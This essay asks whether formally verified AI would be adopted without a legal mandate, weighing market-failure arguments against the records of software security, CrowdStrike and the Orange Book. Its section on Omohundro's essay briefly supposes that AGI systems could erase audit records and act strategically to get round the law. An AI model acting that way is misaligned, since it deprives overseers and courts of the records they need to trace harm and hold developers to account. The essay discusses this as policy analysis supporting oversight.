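# Would AI with proven safety be adopted without a legal requirement? The market-failure arguments and their limits

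## The claim that verified AI will lose without a mandate

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification, with a proof that a machine can check. Programmers have used it to build an operating system kernel, a compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols, but it remains rare in industry, even among makers of medical devices and aircraft. Some AI researchers now propose extending it to AI. Verified AI, in this sense, is an AI system, or the software and hardware around it, that its owner deploys with a machine-checked proof of some stated safety property.

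Some advocates of verified AI expect it to lose commercially unless the law requires it. They argue that the worst harms from AI would fall on people who had no part in the sale, that buyers cannot tell good evidence of safety from bad, and that the software industry has long underinvested in security. The mandate they have in mind would forbid anyone to deploy a system without the specified evidence of safety.

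### What a proof establishes

Suppose a hospital pump takes a requested rate from a keypad and must never deliver more than 5 millilitres an hour. Its program delivers 5 if the request is above 5, and otherwise delivers the requested rate. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. The pump's specification is that for every request *x*, the delivered rate is at most 5.

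A tester would try 3, 5, 6 and perhaps 5,000, and would learn about only those four requests. The proof covers every request by considering two cases. If *x* is above 5, the program delivers 5, which is at most 5. Otherwise, the program delivers *x*, which is at most 5. The specification therefore holds.

Real proofs run to thousands of steps, and people make mistakes in them. So the author writes the proof in a formal language and checks it with a proof checker, a small program that confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. It doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proof-writing one of the best jobs for a language model, because the checker rejects nonsense and the model has to try again.

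A proof shows only that a system meets its specification. A pump can satisfy a limit of 5 millilitres and still deliver nothing, or give 5 millilitres to a child for whom 2 would be too much. To prove that the pump harms no patient, an engineer would need a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment in which the system acts. Here, that environment is the drug, the tubing and the patient's body.

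### Who makes the claim, and in what words

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose that powerful computer hardware should run only programs that carry a proof of compliance with agreed safety rules. They are concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can think as well as a person. They discuss markets only briefly, writing that companies are racing to build AGI and that there is "little indication" that the regulations governments were then drafting would be "sufficient to resist competitive pressures" and prevent its creation.

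That sentence is about the weakness of regulation and doesn't say that verified products would lose to unverified ones. Tegmark and Omohundro make the commercial claim indirectly, through a remedy modeled on medicine. A drug company must satisfy government-appointed experts, such as those of the US Food and Drug Administration, before it can sell a new drug, and they credit that requirement with the industry's huge spending on clinical trials. They argue that a similar rule for AI would bring similar spending on AI safety, which implies that developers would spend far less without one.

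Other parts of the same paper support the opposite conclusion. Neural networks are good at learning, the two argue, but have no special advantage once the learning is over, so verified conventional software could replace them without "a performance hit". A computer would need to check each program's proof only once, and the checking is easy (they cite a checker of 300 lines). If they are right, verified AI would run as fast as its rivals and cost little more to operate, and it is fair to ask why anybody would have to be forced to adopt it.

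Part of their answer is that some people would not want the guarantee even if it were free. They mention a powerful Meta model whose weights leaked within a week of its release to academics, and an anonymous hacker who turned an open-source chatbot into a program with the stated goal of destroying humanity. This is a serious argument for hardware controls, but it concerns malicious users. It would hold even if every respectable company adopted verification, so it is not evidence about whether they will.

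Omohundro makes the commercial claim much more plainly in his 2025 essay *Regulating AGI*. Corporations owe a duty to their shareholders within the limits of the law, he writes, and if governments do not regulate enough, "AI companies will pursue AI profits over preventing harms". The usual corrective is liability, since the prospect of paying victims who sue gives a company a reason to build safer products. Omohundro calls liability "problematic but workable" for today's AI but expects it to fail for AGI. A system that can defeat computer security can also erase the audit records a court would need. Its origin may be impossible to trace, since anyone can download an open model and retrain it on a consumer graphics card. He adds that AGIs will act strategically to get round the law, though he develops this point least.

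Omohundro wants to replace liability with what he calls provable contracts. Each contract is software that controls an AI system's access to equipment. The AI submits a proposed action with a proof that the action obeys the contract's rules, and the software carries out the action only if it can verify the proof.

Both men also signed a longer paper by a much larger group, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which is more mixed on incentives. The paper holds that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already do. It also observes that a technical solution is not enough if the world does not implement it. But it does not predict that verified AI will lose. It says that any costly safety measure creates an incentive to disregard it, a burden the field calls a "safety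 tax", and then argues that verification may carry a lighter tax than testing. Thorough testing costs roughly the same again for each new model, whereas specifications and proof methods, once worked out, could be reused for the next system at a much lower marginal cost. According to the paper, verified systems could plausibly stay competitive with systems that have no guarantee.

The argument about spreading costs has a problem that Dalrymple and colleagues do not address. They want specifications that outside observers can read and challenge, but every competitor can then use those specifications too, so the company that pays to write one is also paying for its rivals.

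Other advocates are even more hopeful. Kleppmann predicts that verification will become mainstream because AI is making proofs cheap, and he expects the last obstacle to be programmers' habits. He does not mention a legal requirement. The British Safeguarded AI programme also includes a plan to make verified AI commercially viable.

### The argument, laid out

None of these works goes through the commercial argument step by step. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows.

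1. The worst losses from an AI failure fall on people who neither sold the system nor bought it, so the price leaves those losses out.
2. Buyers cannot tell good assurance from bad, so they will not pay extra for the good. (Assurance is evidence given to others that a system is safe, whether a proof, a test, an audit or a certificate.)
3. Commercial software has had both problems for decades, and insecure products kept selling.
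4. Therefore, without a mandate, most developers will not adopt verification, and those that do will lose business to those that don't.

Economists call the problem in the first premise an externality, a cost that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, gives the example of a spam campaign of 350 million messages that brought in $2,731 of sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each took two seconds of somebody's time, the recipients lost 1,944 hours, which Herley values at $28,188. The spammer imposed a cost more than ten times the campaign's sales and had no reason to care. The second premise describes what economists call a lemons market, where buyers who cannot judge quality pay an average price and sellers of better products leave.

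These defects need different remedies. If the buyer bears the loss but cannot judge the assurance, a certificate from a trustworthy source might be enough. A certificate won't solve the problem when the loss falls on strangers, because even a perfectly informed buyer has no selfish reason to pay to protect them.

The other two premises offer a mechanism, while the software record offers an analogy that fits more than one mechanism. Kleppmann's first explanation for why so few companies verify their software is that, for most systems, the bugs are expected to cost less than the proofs that would remove them. In the kernel that programmers verified, the proof took 23 lines for every line of code. He says externalities may be part of the reason, because users bear the cost of bugs and developers do not, but adds that even a developer who bore the whole cost would find verification very hard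 and expensive. If he is right, we can infer little from decades of neglect about what companies would do if proofs cost a hundredth as much.

### Not adopting it, and not having to

The prediction that companies will not adopt verification unprompted does not establish that the law should require it, because there are two gaps between the prediction and that recommendation.

One possibility is that companies are right to decline verified AI. Herley's paper makes the classic case for this kind of refusal, though it is about computer users who ignore security advice. He gives the example of an attack that catches 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clean up. Averaged over all users, the harm is just under one second per user per day, so any daily precaution that takes longer wastes more time than the attack does. Similarly, if users spent one minute a day checking web addresses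 for signs of fraud, their time would be worth about a hundred times the total losses from that fraud. Herley calls ignoring such advice rational rejection.

Herley's case for rational rejection mixes two arguments. In the examples above, he adds up everyone's costs and losses and finds that the precaution costs more than it saves. Elsewhere he points out that banks reimburse most of the money that fraudsters take, so users have little to gain from effort that mainly protects the bank. Refusing that effort is also rational for each user, but it could be bad for everyone taken together. Here, "rational rejection" means only declining a protection because it costs more than the harm it would prevent, even when all the harms are counted.

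The other gap is that a mandate is only one remedy. Courts could make developers pay for more of the damage their systems cause. Governments could subsidise proofs, or buy only verified systems for their own use. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues for positive incentives of this sort while binding rules are scarce. It grants that incentives alone may not bring every company up to a high standard, but says they can establish best practice and make any later mandate work better.

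### When a company adopts, and when society gains

Both gaps are easier to see with a little algebra. Let *C* be the yearly cost of verifying a system, *p* the chance in a year that the system causes a disaster, and *L* the total loss if it does, whoever suffers it. Let *r* be the fraction of that risk which the proof removes. Then the proof prevents, on average, a loss of *p·L·r* a year, and society gains when

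*C* < *p·L·r*.

The company sees different numbers. It bears only a share *s* of the loss, through lawsuits, repairs and lost reputation. Against that, a proof may bring in extra revenue *B*, from customers who prefer the verified product or pay more for it. So the company adopts when

*C* < *s·p·L·r* + *B*.

The test for society omits *B* because a contract won from a rival is the rival's loss. When a customer pays more for the protection the proof provides, that protection is already included in *p·L·r*.

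Suppose verification costs £20m a year, and each year there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost £10bn. The expected loss is then £100m a year, of which the company would bear 10%. The company can expect no extra sales from verification.

| | Proof removes half the risk | Proof removes a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of verification | £20m | £20m |
| Expected loss prevented, all parties | £50m | £10m |
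| Company's share of that | £5m | £1m |
| Does the company adopt? | No | No |
| Would society gain if it did? | Yes, by £30m | No, it would lose £10m |

The company declines in both cases. When the proof removes half the risk, the refusal is a market failure, and a mandate would leave the world £30m a year better off. When it removes a tenth, the company is right to decline, and a mandate would waste £10m a year. An outsider who saw only the refusals could not tell the two cases apart, so a list of companies that did not verify their software, however long, cannot show whether a mandate would help.

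The company would voluntarily adopt the proof that removes half the risk if it bore more than 40% of the loss, or if verification brought in more than £15m a year in extra revenue. It would also adopt this proof if the cost fell to £4m a year, since its own share of the saving is £5m. At that price, rejecting the weaker proof, which removes a tenth of the risk, would change from a rational choice into a market failure. The weaker proof would save everyone together £10m for £4m, but the company would still reject it because its own share is only £1m. Cheaper proofs therefore lead to more voluntary adoption, but they can also strengthen the case for a mandate where companies still don't adopt them.

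The rule is crude because it treats a 1% chance of losing £10bn as equal to a certain loss of £100m, which few people would accept if the loss were a catastrophe. It also assumes that somebody knows *p* and *L*, and for the most capable AI systems people disagree enormously about both. If *p* is 0.1% instead of 1%, even the better proof prevents only £5m of expected loss, a quarter of its cost. If *L* is large enough, the cost hardly matters, which is roughly the conclusion Tegmark and Omohundro reach when they ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. Two people who agree about how markets work can therefore disagree about a mandate just because they estimate *p* and *L* differently.

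### Four questions to put to any case

The terms *p* and *L* enter both tests in the same way. The other four distinguish companies that adopt from those that don't, and refusals that harm society from those that don't. Each of these four gives a question to ask about a real case.

The share of the loss that the company bears is *s*. In software, customers or strangers have usually borne the loss. Dean Ball, whose account of the law Omohundro recommends, explains why in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*: most liability for accidents concerns harm in the physical world, courts have no settled standard of care for programmers, and software companies sell their products as is, under contracts that disclaim all liability. Even under a strict law, a company with £1bn cannot pay for a £10bn disaster, so its share cannot exceed 10%. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.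 Omohundro in effect argues that with AGI, *s* will fall towards zero, because nobody will be able to show whose system did the damage.

*B* depends mostly on whether buyers can tell a proof of something important from a proof of something trivial. If they cannot, they have no reason to pay more for either, and a company that has done the harder work cannot charge for it.

The cost of proof, *C*, has to include the labour of writing proofs, the specification, any delay to the product, and any loss of speed or ability in the finished system. Savings should be subtracted, since a proof can spare a company some testing or let it change its code more confidently.

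*r* stands for whether the proof covers the harm. It is the easiest term to overlook, because a valid proof can seem complete. Kleppmann expects that as machines take over writing proofs, the hard part will be knowing whether they proved the properties people cared about. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that some valuable properties are easy to state, for instance that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Both points are fair, and the share of total risk covered by easily stated properties will vary from system to system.

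Omohundro's essay includes a case where conditions favour adoption without a mandate. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves money automatically when set conditions are met. He notes that many organisations running such programs pay for formal verification because an error can lose their participants' money, and he mentions no law requiring this. The people who stand to lose are the organisation's own customers, who can take their money elsewhere. The programs also tend to be short, and the main failure to prevent, a transfer that should not have happened, is close to something a specification can state outright. It is less obvious that customers can judge the proofs, and they may well rely on the reputation of whoever did the checking.

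## Commercial software since 2001: why insecure products kept selling

People who expect verified AI to fail without a mandate point to ordinary software, whose makers prospered for decades while selling insecure products. The best-known explanation is economic. In 2001 the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that bad incentives were at least as much to blame as technical shortcomings. He rejected the common view that better technical tools, including formal proofs, would solve the problem.

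He began with cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer, who found it almost impossible to meet, and the banks grew careless until epidemics of fraud hit them. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security than European ones, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

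### Why it paid to ship first

Anderson traces insecure software to the economics of software markets. A program becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it, partly because other companies then write add-ons for it. The first copy may cost millions to produce and the next almost nothing, so competition on price alone would drive the price towards zero. Sellers therefore need another way to keep their customers, such as switching costs. If each of 10,000 customers would lose £500 by moving to a rival product, the rival has to offer something worth £500 more to win any of them, and in theory those customers are worth £5m to the company that already has them.

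Software markets tend to end up with one dominant company, so entering early is a huge advantage. While one company spends a year removing flaws, a rival signs up the customers. Microsoft's reputed philosophy was to ship on Tuesday and get it right by version 3, which Anderson calls perfectly rational in such a market.

Security also annoyed the outside programmers whose applications made a platform worth buying. Strict controls would have made their work harder and the platform less attractive. Windows NT had access controls, but they were largely irrelevant because most applications ran with administrator privileges or something close to them. Verification would have caused delays as well as making outside programmers' work harder, since a proof takes time to write and usually restricts what other people's code may do.

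### Who pays for a flaw, and who can see it

In early 2000 attackers took over large numbers of poorly protected computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Anderson repeats an observation by the economist Hal Varian that computer owners might spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but would hardly spend $1 to keep attackers from using their machines against Amazon or Microsoft. In *The Threat*, Anderson later gave a two-person version of the idea: if Alice guards a system and Bob bears the losses when it fails, security breaks down.

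Even buyers who bear the loss themselves have trouble rewarding good security, because they can't easily tell which products are secure. Anderson illustrates this with George Akerlof's "lemons market" for used cars. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers start by offering the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000 and only bad cars are sold. Official evaluations might have solved this problem, but under the European scheme and its successor the vendor chose and paid the evaluator, and so had an incentive to look for a lenient one.

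Another of Anderson's arguments bears on proof more directly than he says. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, and each would take a billion hours of testing to find, on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender with 10 million hours a year will find about 10,000, so the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only 1%. (Anderson prints 100,000 and 10%, which would require ten times as many hours.) Because the attacker needs only one bug and the defender must find them all, testing cannot secure a large program, whereas a proof that covers every input could. Anderson's own solution is to make the security-critical part small enough that people can find its bugs, but he doubts that vendors will do so soon, because it would make developers' work harder.

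By 2006 this way of thinking had become a field of research. In *The Economics of Information Security*, a review in *Science*, Anderson and Moore (2006) described incentives as becoming as important as technical design in systems whose parts belong to people with different interests. In a companion paper, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), they write that most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers are not rewarded for strengthening their code. They add that some evaluation schemes are so badly run that approved products are less secure than random ones.

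### When one company's protection depends on another's

Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal gave another reason for low security spending in *Interdependent Security* (2003). An airline can screen its own passengers' bags and still lose an aircraft to a bomb in a bag that another airline failed to check. Computer networks have the same weakness, because an intruder can enter through a less careful partner.

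The simplest model has two companies. Each faces a probability *p* of a direct attack that causes a loss *L*, and can remove that risk by paying *c*. An unprotected partner can also pass on an attack with probability *q*, which the company cannot prevent. A company suffers the loss at most once. Paying *c* therefore avoids an expected loss of *p·L* if the partner is protected, but only *p*·(1 − *q*)·*L* if it is not, because the company may then suffer the loss anyway.

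In a simple example, two companies that are partners would each lose £10m in a successful attack. Each has a 10% chance of being attacked directly and a 30% chance of catching an attack from its partner if the partner is unprotected. Protection costs £800,000 and stops only direct attacks. It saves a company £1m on average if its partner is protected, but only £700,000 if not, which is less than it costs. So either both companies will buy protection or neither will, and neither gains by changing course alone. If a company had ten unprotected partners, each posing the same 30% risk, protection would save it only about £28,000.

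An agreement between the two companies, or a large customer that insists on protection, might be enough to move them from the bad outcome to the good one. Kunreuther and Heal's model therefore explains neglect but doesn't show that only a law could end it. The model also doesn't apply to every system. If a bank verifies its own payment software and its suppliers' failures can't reach that software, the bank gets the whole benefit of the proof, however careless the suppliers are.

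### How much spending is enough

The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb worked out how much a company should spend on its own protection in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Let *v* be the chance of a breach if the company spends nothing more, *L* its loss from a breach, and *z* its extra spending. Spending lowers the chance of a breach to *S*(*z*), and each extra pound lowers it by less than the last. The company's net gain is

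(*v* − *S*(*z*))·*L* − *z*,

and it should keep spending until the next pound saves exactly one pound of expected loss. One of the two families of functions that Gordon and Loeb studied is

*S*(*z*) = *v* / (*αz* + 1)^*β*,

where *α* and *β* describe how well the spending works.

Suppose a breach would cost a company £10m and has a 50% chance of happening, so the expected loss is £5m. If *β* is 1, and *α* is 1 with *z* in millions of pounds, the next pound spent on security saves 5/(*z* + 1)² pounds. This equals £1 when *z* is √5 − 1, or about 1.24. The company should therefore spend £1.24m, which cuts the chance of a breach from 50% to 22%, and accept the remaining expected loss of £2.2m. If the spending were a tenth as effective, with *α* at 0.1, the first pound would save only 50p and the company should spend nothing.

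Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both families of functions, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss. In the example it is 25%. So a company that spends only a small fraction of its expected loss may be acting sensibly.

But the 37% limit depends on the shape of the function relating spending to risk. In 2006 Kjell Hausken and Jan Willemson separately published functions for which the best level of spending exceeds the limit. Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved that the limit holds when each extra pound cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion as the pound before, or a smaller one.

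Proof probably violates that condition, because a half-finished proof may remove almost no risk, while a finished one removes all the risk it covers. If a proof cost £4.9m and eliminated the whole £5m expected loss, the company should buy it, even though the price is 98% of the loss. The limit is therefore a poor guide to how much a company should pay for verification.

The model also leaves out other people's losses unless somebody adds them to *L*. If the same breach would cost customers a further £10m, the best spending for the company and its customers together rises to £2.16m, but a company that counts only its own £10m loss would still spend £1.24m.

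*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a function of the same form for AI, with safety training data in place of security spending. In its setup, a developer supplies a model to several competing companies, which pay for any accidents. Those companies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may invest too little because it does not receive the full benefit, which is also Alice and Bob's problem. The analysis covers lesser harms, such as toxic output and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophes.

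### What security failures cost the companies that had them

Sasha Romanosky measured these costs in *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (2016), using a commercial database of about 12,000 incidents between 2004 and 2015, mostly at American organisations. Only a minority of the entries included a cost. Among those, the typical incident cost the company less than $200,000, which was about as much as it spent on computer security in a year and 0.4% of its annual revenue. The average data breach cost nearly $6m, because a few were extremely expensive.

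Romanosky's result suggests that many companies had little financial reason to spend more on security. But he counted only the companies' own costs, such as investigations, customer notices, settlements and fines. He did not count the time and money lost by people whose records were stolen, so his figures don't measure the total loss.

Share prices should reflect future losses too, such as customers who leave. Katherine Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou (2003) studied 43 reported breaches at listed American companies between 1995 and 2000, and compared each company's share price with the price expected from the wider market's movements. Breaches of confidential data cost shareholders about 5% of the company's value. For other breaches, the researchers found no statistically significant effect.

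Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal (2007) studied 147 announcements of flaws in vendors' software and found that the vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value on average. For a large company that can be hundreds of millions of dollars, so vendors did pay something for insecurity. But share prices don't measure what the flaws cost customers, so they can't show whether vendors paid enough.

### The CrowdStrike outage

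The division of losses is unusually clear in the case of CrowdStrike, which sells protection against hackers. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to systems. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, its program tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. The program ran inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, so its failure crashed the whole computer.

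Parametrix, a company that insures businesses against outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4bn in direct losses at the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that. CrowdStrike reported outage costs of $34m in the following quarter and $21m in the one after, together about 1% of Parametrix's estimate. It also gave customers extra products and flexible terms, which reduced its revenue by tens of millions of dollars. Its shares fell by 11% on the day and by more than a third within weeks, but recovered by early 2025. CrowdStrike retained about 97% of its subscription revenue, as one would expect where switching is expensive.

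Contracts explain much of the gap. Dean Ball's account of software sold "as is" applies to large customers as well as consumers. Delta Air Lines said the CrowdStrike outage cost it about $500m, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions. Delta sued in a Georgia court, alleging that CrowdStrike had not tested the update on even one computer. In May 2025 the judge allowed the main claims to proceed, including gross negligence, which courts often do not let a company excuse by contract. But a federal judge in Texas dismissed a suit by stranded passengers in 2025 and one by CrowdStrike's shareholders in January 2026.

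A proof that the program never reads beyond the end of a list could have ruled out this failure. That property is one of the easiest to specify, and programmers have proved it for many programs. But under the adoption rule, a company that bears around 1% of the loss has little reason to pay for the proof.

However, CrowdStrike could have avoided the 2024 outage without a proof, by checking the length of the input list or by sending the update to a few thousand computers first. Afterwards, it promised to do both. The outage is good evidence that a company may skip cheap precautions when it bears only a small share of the loss, but weaker evidence that a proof was the right precaution.

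### The $71 trillion claim

Omohundro writes that people have lost over $71 trillion in total, and that many have died, because programmers did not prove their software secure. The text of his essay doesn't explain the calculation.

One well-known series of estimates gives a total close to Omohundro's figure. *Cybercrime To Cost The World $9.5 trillion USD annually in 2024* (Morgan, 2023), a press release from the research company Cybersecurity Ventures, puts the cost of cybercrime at $3 trillion in 2015 and forecasts $10.5 trillion in 2025. If the cost grew at a steady rate between those years, the total for 2015 through 2025 would be about $67 trillion. Omohundro does not mention the series, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

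If he did rely on it, his claim has a poor basis. Warner (2021) traced the $3 trillion starting point to a 2014 report by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy McKinsey. In that report, $3 trillion was a forecast of the economic value the world might lose over the six years to 2020 if new regulation slowed innovation in technologies such as cloud computing. Somebody then presented it as the cost of crime in a single year.

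More careful estimates are far lower. Gross (2018), in *The Cost of Cybercrime*, reported on a 2018 study by a Washington think tank and the security company McAfee that put the cost of cybercrime at $600bn a year, or 0.8% of world output. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, compared 27 estimates and then made their own by scaling up a British government survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, and adding global spending on defence against cybercrime. The total was about $500bn a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100bn to $1 trillion. They list the $9.5 trillion estimate among those with no published method.

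If annual losses stayed at today's level, cybercrime at $500bn a year would take 142 years to cost $71 trillion. Even at the top of the interval, it would take 71 years. Lukosiute and colleagues leave out some costs, including business interruption and stolen intellectual property, so the true total could be higher, but the omissions would have to be very large to make up the difference.

Their work also shows how much these totals depend on the share of losses that victims are assumed to report. Americans reported $16.6bn of losses to the FBI in 2024. If victims report one loss in ten, and losses elsewhere are in proportion to national income, the worldwide figure is about $630bn. If they report nine in ten, it is about $70bn.

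Estimates also become very large when they count every kind of software failure, not only crime. *The Cost of Poor Software Quality in the US* (2022), from the industry consortium CISQ, puts the cost at $2.41 trillion or more for a single year. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) cite a related figure of $1.56 trillion for American software failures and write that such costs "cry out" for validation techniques such as formal verification.

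Slides by Krasner (2021), who wrote CISQ's reports, already include the $1.56 trillion figure and show the kind of data behind it. A software-testing company counted 606 major failures in 2017, with a total loss of $1.7 trillion "in assets" at 314 companies, or $2.8bn per failure. That average is more than half of what the CrowdStrike outage cost the largest American companies. WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in the same year, cost perhaps $10bn on the highest estimate that Lukosiute and colleagues cite. It is hard to believe that most of the other 605 failures were on that scale.

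Even an accurate total would not show what the lack of proofs had cost. Nearly $200bn of the $500bn is losses by individuals, much of it from fraud, and no proof about software stops a victim from sending money to a scammer. Some of the remainder comes from weak passwords, late updates and dishonest employees. One would also have to subtract the cost of writing the proofs, which was very high for most of the period. In the adoption rule, the $71 trillion is at best a total for *p·L*, whereas the case for proof depends on *p·L·r* minus *C*. The figure does support the more modest claim that insecure software has been expensive.

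### Voluntary improvement and its limits

Companies have sometimes improved security without a law requiring it. In January 2002, weeks after Anderson presented his paper, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to choose security when it conflicted with adding features. Microsoft then stopped work on Windows for about two months while its programmers took training and searched their code for flaws. Two destructive worms had spread through Microsoft's products the year before, and an analyst at the consultancy Gartner had advised affected businesses to replace its web server. Although Microsoft had a dominant product, customers who could credibly leave still had influence over the company.

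Microsoft also adopted a form of proof. Its researchers built SLAM, a tool that can automatically prove that a device driver (the code that lets Windows operate a printer or a graphics card) follows particular rules for calling the kernel. Microsoft released it to driver writers as Static Driver Verifier. Other companies wrote most of the drivers, but users blamed Microsoft when one of them crashed Windows, so those companies' errors also hurt Microsoft. The tool covered a limited set of rules and didn't require a specialist to write proofs by hand.

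In May 2024 the American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, tried to encourage such changes across the industry by launching the Secure by Design pledge with 68 companies. More than 250 eventually signed, promising to work for a year towards seven goals, including wider use of multi-factor authentication, fewer default passwords, and fewer flaws of at least one common type. The pledge wasn't legally binding, each company reported its own progress, and none of the goals required proof.

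The government's support then weakened. The two officials who had led the programme, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left CISA in April 2025. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a related rule that required federal software suppliers to attest that they used secure development practices, and left each agency to decide whether to require this. The signatories may have kept their promises anyway, but that is hard to establish because they report their own results.

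The European Union made security a legal requirement through the Cyber Resilience Act, which came into force in December 2024 and covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. Manufacturers must design products securely and deal with vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities applies from 11 September 2026, and most other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The maximum fine is €15m or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

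Manufacturers may assess their own compliance for most products, and the act requires no machine-checked proof. A separate EU product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and stops sellers from excluding liability by contract. It lets only individuals claim compensation for injury and some kinds of damage, so it would not help an airline in Delta's position.

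The Cyber Resilience Act sets a minimum standard regardless of who bears the loss, while the directive shifts some of the loss to the manufacturer and lets it choose its own precautions. A manufacturer could respond to either law with better testing, without considering verification.

### From ordinary security to proof

The software record suggests that many AI companies will spend too little on safety where their customers or strangers bear the losses and buyers cannot judge the product. Companies that skipped cheap precautions are unlikely to pay for expensive ones. Sloan and Warner, who study mass-market software, think that almost everyone would be better off with far fewer vulnerabilities. The cash machines, Microsoft's change of course and the CrowdStrike outage all suggest that companies' behaviour depends heavily on how much of the loss they bear.

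The record is much weaker evidence on whether companies were wrong to do without proof. In most of the failures above, a company could have removed much of the risk with ordinary measures, so a proof would have added less benefit than the total loss suggests. Requiring those measures might have achieved most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost.

Omohundro himself explains the rarity of formal methods without appealing to market failure. In an online discussion some weeks after the CrowdStrike outage, he wrote that testing is "pretty good" and that programmers can fix errors when they appear, whereas chip makers use formal methods more because hardware errors cost much more to fix after sale. This explanation is close to rational rejection. He thinks the reasoning fails against attackers, who look for the rare inputs that testers miss, and he expects AI to make such attackers common.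 It would also fail for an AI system whose first serious error could not be undone. Few products were like that in the decades when software companies sold first and repaired later.

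## Two public buyers of proved software: the Pentagon and the Paris metro

A government that wants proved software may be able to get it without passing a law, by announcing that it will buy such software and waiting for companies to make it. The US Defense Department tried this in the 1980s. Digital Equipment, then one of the world's largest computer makers, spent most of that decade building a product for the highest security grade, got it working, and cancelled it in 1990. A few years later RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro, wanted proved software for a driverless line. Passengers have relied on that software since October 1998.

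### What the Pentagon wanted proved

The military used to process secrets on computers in locked vaults, which became impractical once many people could use one machine at once. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes an Air Force transport command that by 1970 wanted to handle a few classified missions on a computer that uncleared staff also used. Experts advised that no existing technology could do this safely. In 1972 a panel led by James Anderson estimated that the lack of computers that could do so cost $100m a year. The Pentagon itself bore that loss, so this was not a case of harm to outsiders.

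The Air Force and other agencies first paid for research prototypes. In the late 1970s a Pentagon official, Steve Walker, changed the strategy so that the government would publish security criteria and grade the products that companies already sold. It published the criteria in August 1983, and people called them the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. A revised edition of December 1985 became part of the Department of Defense Computer Security Center's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985), a set of manuals that remained in force until 2000.

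The table simplifies the grades and gives the number of evaluations that Lipner records at each between 1984 and 1998. Some products went through more than one evaluation.

| Grade | What it added | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users control who may open their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins and a record of what each user did | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels that the system enforces | 28 |
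| B2 | A formal model of the security rules | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design obeys the model | 5 |
| A1 | A proof that the design obeys the model | 4 |

The formal model usually had two rules. A program may read only information at or below its own secrecy level, and may write only to files at or above that level. The second rule guards against a hidden malicious program. If a user with Top Secret clearance runs one, it can read Top Secret files, but it can't copy them into a Secret file for someone else to read.

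To earn an A1 grade, a company had to write a formal specification of what each operation in its system did, and use an approved software tool to help show that no operation could break the rules. For example, if an operation copies file *a* to file *b* only when *b* has at least as high a label as *a*, the copy cannot move information to a lower label. If the system starts in a secure state and every operation preserves security, no sequence of operations can make it insecure.

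A1 required a proof about the design, but not a proof that the program carried out the design correctly. Early drafts had a higher grade, A2, that would have required the second proof, but it ended up in a speculative section on what might come after A1. Labour was the obstacle. On one project of the period, trained specialists verified two to six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. At that rate, proving the almost 50,000 program statements in Digital's system would have taken one person 38 to 114 years.

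The compromise divided the experts. The computer scientists Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built one of the best-known theorem provers, wrote in 1985 that nobody should trust a program because of a proof about its design, and called the official standard nonsense. Peter Neumann, who had led work on an early provably secure operating system, replied to this kind of objection that a proof about code is worthless if the specification is wrong, and that the quickest gains came from finding flaws in designs. Neumann's argument is reasonable for a developer looking for mistakes. But a buyer wants to know whether the delivered system is secure, and Boyer and Moore were right that a proof about the design does not show that.

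### Digital's working product

Digital built a security kernel, a small core program through which every access to data must pass. The kernel was also a virtual machine monitor, which divides one physical computer into several simulated ones. Each simulated computer had its own secrecy level and could run Digital's ordinary operating systems, so customers could keep using their existing applications.

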